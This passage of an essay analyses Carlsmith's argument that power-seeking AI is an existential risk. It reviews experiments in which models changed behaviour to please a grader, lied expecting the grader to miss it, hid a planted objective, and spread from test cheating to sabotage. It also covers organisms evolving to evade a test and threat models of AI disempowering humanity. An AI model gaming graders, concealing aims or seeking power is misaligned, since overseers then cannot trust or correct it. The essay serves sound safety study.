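Carlsmith's definition doesn't settle how to classify a model that wants approval for its own sake. If the "criterion" is the grader's verdict, the model is motivated by the criterion, and the only possible problem is the proxy. If the criterion is the behaviour that the grader rewards, such as writing honest code, the model has a different objective. The second reading fits Carlsmith's argument better, because he discusses criteria that fully capture the behaviour people want, and a grader's approval is not a behaviour.

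The o3 experiment is therefore evidence of a problem with search, since the models changed their behaviour when they believed the grader wanted something else. There was probably also a problem with proxies. In one transcript, the late version reasoned that the grader would run tests on its code, and that these would fail if it kept its promise, and it expected the grader to ignore the lie.

In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, a model that values approval for its own sake resembles a corrigibly aligned system, while a model that seeks approval to avoid being changed is deceptively aligned. The experiment cannot distinguish between them because both follow the grader. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that some similar motives are at least about as plausible as wanting a high reward on the current task but carry different risks.

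### How far the o3 result extends

Højmark and colleagues planted beliefs about the grader, but not a desire to please it. Their experiment is therefore better evidence about objectives that arise by themselves than an experiment with a deliberately misaligned model would be. The same documents had a larger effect on later versions of o3, so a bias in the documents cannot easily explain the increase. But the evidence that the effect grew comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The extra training on documents could also have altered the models in other ways.

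*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes a similar test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and the effect did not replicate. This is a reason not to assume that all reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers, though Højmark and colleagues caution that a negative result on a new model could also mean that the documents did not work properly.

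They had more success with two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in a version of Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the models' methods of cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than specific ways to cheat. The flawed tests were a problem with proxies, and the broader tendency to follow the grader is evidence of a problem with search. But Redwood chose to reward cheating, so the result does not show how often such a tendency arises when developers try to prevent it.

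Reward-seeking may spread as training becomes more varied, because a trick such as skipping difficult tests works only in some environments, whereas finding out what the grader rewards can help in almost all of them. *Physics of RL* presents a toy model in which sufficiently diverse training made reward-seeking dominate even when it was rare at the start. If real models behave similarly, adding more varied mazes to stop an agent from seeking arrows could instead favour an agent that studies how its developers score it.

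### Planted objectives and wider effects

Researchers sometimes plant an objective in a model to see whether others can find it. Anthropic trained a language model to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that imitate human ratings during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) released a public copy of this experiment for other researchers to test their methods on. The model's objective depends on flaws in a proxy, and uncovering it resembles the task developers would face if search produced a hidden objective. But the researchers planted the objective, so the experiment is not evidence that ordinary training would produce it.

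Other experiments at Anthropic, which Højmark and colleagues cite, came closer to producing an objective that nobody planted. Researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it in some of the company's real coding environments. It learned to cheat, and it also began to reason about malicious goals and attempted sabotage. The cheating was a problem with proxies, because the environments rewarded it. The spread to sabotage looks more like a problem with search, since the researchers had taught the model to cheat but not to pursue those goals. But the training began with a faulty criterion, so the experiments do not show that a correct one would have had the same effect.

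Good behaviour can also generalise. OpenAI included a small amount of training for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction in a model's wider training. The model improved on dozens of evaluations, including tests of deception and reward hacking, and some of the gains came in subjects and grading set-ups that the training had not covered. This is evidence against the idea that selecting for good behaviour teaches a model to behave well only on its training tasks. It is weaker evidence about the model's objective, because a reward-seeker that recognised the evaluations would also try to do well on them.

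## The place of the problem in Carlsmith's probability estimates

The search problem is one of several reasons behind Carlsmith's third premise, that practically PS-aligned APS systems will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy. Carlsmith gives this premise a probability of 40%, assuming that the first two premises, on feasibility and incentives, are true. He does not estimate how often search will give AI systems the wrong objective.

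### What goes into the 40%

Problems with proxies and problems with search both make it harder to give a system the right objective. Carlsmith adds two difficulties that make a wrong objective harder to detect. First, developers do not fully understand the networks they train, and even a good understanding might not let them predict the plans of a system far more intelligent than they are. Second, a system with a bad objective may try to deceive its testers, a problem that does not arise with other dangerous technologies such as nuclear plants.

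These difficulties overlap, so dividing the 40% among them would make little sense. For example, a better understanding of AI systems might not stop search from producing bad objectives, but it would help developers catch them before deployment.

### Why he stops at 40%

Carlsmith expects full PS-alignment to be very difficult, especially if developers keep relying on search. He finds practical alignment much harder to judge, because it also depends on what a system can do and which situations it encounters. For example, an APS system might be excellent at one kind of cancer research but poor at hacking and persuasion. It could have the wrong objective and still never encounter a situation in which seeking power was worth the risk.

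He also thinks that training strongly against any power-seeking that developers observe might go "a long way". In a reply published in Nate Soares's critique of the report, *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Carlsmith gives some probability to the hypothesis that AI systems "just do what you train them to do". If they do, the search problem would rarely arise, and developers could discourage power-seeking even if their criterion were a poor proxy for human values in other ways.

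An experiment that Carlsmith mentions in a footnote shows how this could go wrong. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated organisms from evolving to replicate faster. After each mutation, his program tested the mutant in isolation and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test and stop replicating until it was over. Ofria then randomised the test's inputs, and the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them passed. They could evolve this way without understanding that they were being tested, because the program deleted only the mutants it detected replicating faster.

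The premise also requires that a misaligned system people would want to deploy be much easier to build than an aligned one, so it can be false even if alignment is hard. A misaligned system could make people want to deploy it by hiding its aims, but Carlsmith regards that as fairly specific behaviour, since the system would have to care about getting deployed, gain enough from it, and escape detection by people looking for deception. Without successful deception, he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems. But developers might still misjudge how a useful system will behave in new situations, or knowingly take a risk because a competitor is about to deploy a similar system.

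### Robots that nobody would buy

If developers cannot give house-cleaning robots the right objectives, Carlsmith expects companies to have trouble making a profitable robot, rather than many robots to end up killing people's cats. Visible failures are expensive. He cites an estimate that the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft led to about $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

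This commercial filter would stop some search failures, but it is least useful against the systems that worry Carlsmith most. A maze robot that sought green arrows would fail for the first customer whose arrow was in the wrong place. But the would-be factory manager would do its job well for as long as that suited it, so customers would have no reason to reject it.

Carlsmith compares AI systems with unintended objectives to genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than humans and will design vaccines or cure cancer in return for food and entertainment. The chimpanzees do not care about being helpful, and would seize power if that got them more food. Scientists could keep them in a laboratory at first, but a pandemic would create strong pressure to use them more widely.

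Soares doubts that a system would need to look very good. He imagines developers who find their system drawing up plans to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans no longer appear, and carry on. Carlsmith thinks such a discovery would cause much more alarm. But he can easily imagine another of Soares's scenarios, in which a team deploys an unsafe system because a state has already deployed a copy more recklessly.

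### From an unintended objective to power-seeking

Search could give a system an unintended objective without making it seek power. Carlsmith expects a system with an unintended objective to seek power by default, because power helps with almost any objective. He calls this hypothesis instrumental convergence. He says the step from an unintended objective to power-seeking is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead.

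Carlsmith illustrates the idea with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. OpenAI rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing the hiders. Both teams learned to take control of blocks and ramps without being rewarded for it. OpenAI did not try to discourage this behaviour, so the experiment is not evidence that it would survive training against it.

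In Open Philanthropy's reviewer questions, Ben Garfinkel gives a counterexample in which a system is misaligned but doesn't seek power. Developers penalise the system for anything close to violence and for walking through a fire exit, but the training environment has only one fire exit. The system later walks through other fire exits but remains peaceful. Carlsmith found the example useful, and agreed that a missing constraint, such as "don't use fire exits", gives a system less of an obvious reason to seek power than a goal of bringing about some outcome. He also thought it might be better to ask directly how likely training is to produce power-seeking, instead of first asking about misalignment in general.

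Garfinkel makes a related point with a toy car that can turn its engine on or leave it off. Almost any goal about where the car should go requires the engine. But if people consistently give the car negative feedback for starting its engine, the car will quickly learn to leave it off. Giving the car more speeds would make the engine useful for many more goals without making it any harder to learn to leave the engine off. The number of goals for which power is useful is therefore a poor measure of how hard it is to train a system not to seek power. However, the car cannot plan, and Garfinkel acknowledges that planning might make a difference.

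Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose power.

Carlsmith argues that the leading arguments do not establish the last claim, which is the one needed for catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI system could likewise be misaligned trivially, for example by caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. To be willing to disempower humanity, it would have to care far too little about that outcome, or care about something else so much that it outweighed the harm.

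Thorstad also argues that known cases of goal misgeneralization fall far short of this. In one, an agent trained to open chests with keys began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He expects capable systems with broad training to make fewer such mistakes. As an illustration, he told the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research, it refused for sensible moral reasons. But a system can understand what people want without wanting it, as Carlsmith's banana-seekers do.

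Thorstad is right that the usefulness of power does not by itself show that a system will seize it. But his bank example depends on scruples he already has. If training reliably gives AI systems similar scruples, a mistaken objective may do little harm. The search problem is a reason to doubt that training will do this, since a system could behave scrupulously in training for other reasons. Carlsmith has since admitted that his 2021 report was "somewhat guilty" of neglecting the detailed trade-offs an AI system would face in deciding whether to seek power.

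### Multiplying the premises

Carlsmith gives each premise a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, then multiplies them:

65% × 80% × 40% × 65% × 40% × 95% ≈ 5.1%

He rounds this to 5% and would add perhaps a percentage point or two for catastrophes from power-seeking AI that don't fit all six premises.

The next four results are recalculations from his figures, not his published estimates. If the other premises stay the same, lowering the third to 15% gives 1.9%, raising it to 58% gives 7.4%, and treating it as certain gives 12.8%. If the first two premises are certain and the third stays at 40%, the result is 9.9%.

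So even certainty that alignment is difficult would only multiply Carlsmith's total by two and a half. But this probably understates the importance of the search problem, which also affects the fourth and fifth premises. Carlsmith hopes that people will learn from small failures before large ones occur, but they might correct a system's behaviour without correcting its objective. For example, punishing a system for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. Anyone who becomes more worried about search therefore has reason to raise the probabilities of the fourth and fifth premises too.

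When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate varied between 1% and 10%, partly depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He announced this in notes that include neither a reason nor new figures for the individual premises.

Some critics think the method itself produces estimates that are too low. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2022), Eli Lifland objects that Carlsmith asks how humanity might avoid a catastrophe rather than how it might reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Soares has a similar concern that a long list of premises can make catastrophe seem to require many things to go wrong, when survival may require many things to go right.

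Carlsmith acknowledges that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, and may not fully take in the assumption that the earlier ones are true. As a check, he wrote a version with only three premises:

65% × 35% × 20% ≈ 4.6%

The 35% is Carlsmith's estimate for alignment difficulty. It is lower than the original 40% because this version does not assume strong incentives to build APS systems, and without them a misaligned system is less likely to look attractive. The similar total only weakly supports the original estimate, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had tried to keep his figures consistent.

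### How others rated the third premise

Open Philanthropy collected estimates from other reviewers, including the philosopher David Wallace and two writers on the future of AI, Daniel Kokotajlo and Leopold Aschenbrenner. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked for estimates from superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events.

| | Third premise | Existential catastrophe by 2070 |
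|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 0.1% | 0.00002% |
| Garfinkel | 15% | 0.4% |
| Wallace | 30% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 40% | 0.5% |
| Carlsmith (2021) | 40% | 5% |
| Superforecasters (2023) | 58% | 1% |
| Kokotajlo | 75% | 65% |
| Soares | 95% | more than 77% |

Soares was rating the version with three premises, so his 95% is comparable with Carlsmith's 35%.

Wallace suspects that people will not be able to build APS systems until they understand a good deal about their goals. He also doubts that developers will teach goals through anything as crude as training data. If he is right, the search problem might largely disappear before it became dangerous. But Carlsmith observes that developers do not need to understand their models to train bigger ones on harder tasks. Progress since 2021 supports Carlsmith on this point, because developers have built far more capable models while still shaping their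 behaviour largely through training.

Soares thinks alignment could fail without being extraordinarily difficult, if it takes longer than the time between the first sufficiently capable system and the first disastrous deployment. He compares hoping that alignment will be easy to hoping that one's code will have no bugs, and cites the invention of condoms as evidence against this hope. Carlsmith expects developers to have years of experience with systems advanced enough for them to learn about the real problem, and to get increasing help from AI. Much of their disagreement is therefore about how much time people will have to fix bad objectives, as well as how often search will produce them.

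Aschenbrenner agrees with Carlsmith about the third premise but reaches an overall probability only a tenth as high. He thinks APS systems are less likely to arrive by 2070 and that people could correct misaligned ones relatively easily. He also suspects that any systems that escaped correction would have only subtly wrong values.

### Where the superforecasters differ

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises and much more optimistic about the rest. This table compares their final medians with his estimates and shows the running product of each set.

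| Premise | Carlsmith | Product so far | Superforecasters | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

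The product of the superforecasters' estimates is twice Carlsmith's after three premises, but about a tenth of his after five. Their final product of 0.2% is lower than the 1% in the previous table because the 1% is the median of their direct answers about the whole argument, and multiplying the medians for each premise need not give that same number.

The estimates differ most on whether misaligned systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to disempower humanity. Carlsmith agrees that damage on that scale is very different from disempowerment, since a trillion dollars is only about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. But he thinks a world with failures that large would already be in a dire position, and he is not confident that people would recover control.

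Superforecasters who agreed on the third premise could still differ widely on the overall risk. Two gave the premise a probability of 100%. One was also certain that a trillion dollars of damage would follow, and put the overall risk at 12%. The other gave that damage a probability of 0.001%, and put the overall risk at 0.000002%.

Carlsmith said in 2023 that the superforecasters' results had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view but had not moved him heavily towards theirs. He did not find their written arguments very persuasive, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such long-term questions. He was especially reluctant to defer to them on the sixth premise, which he regards as largely a matter of ethics.
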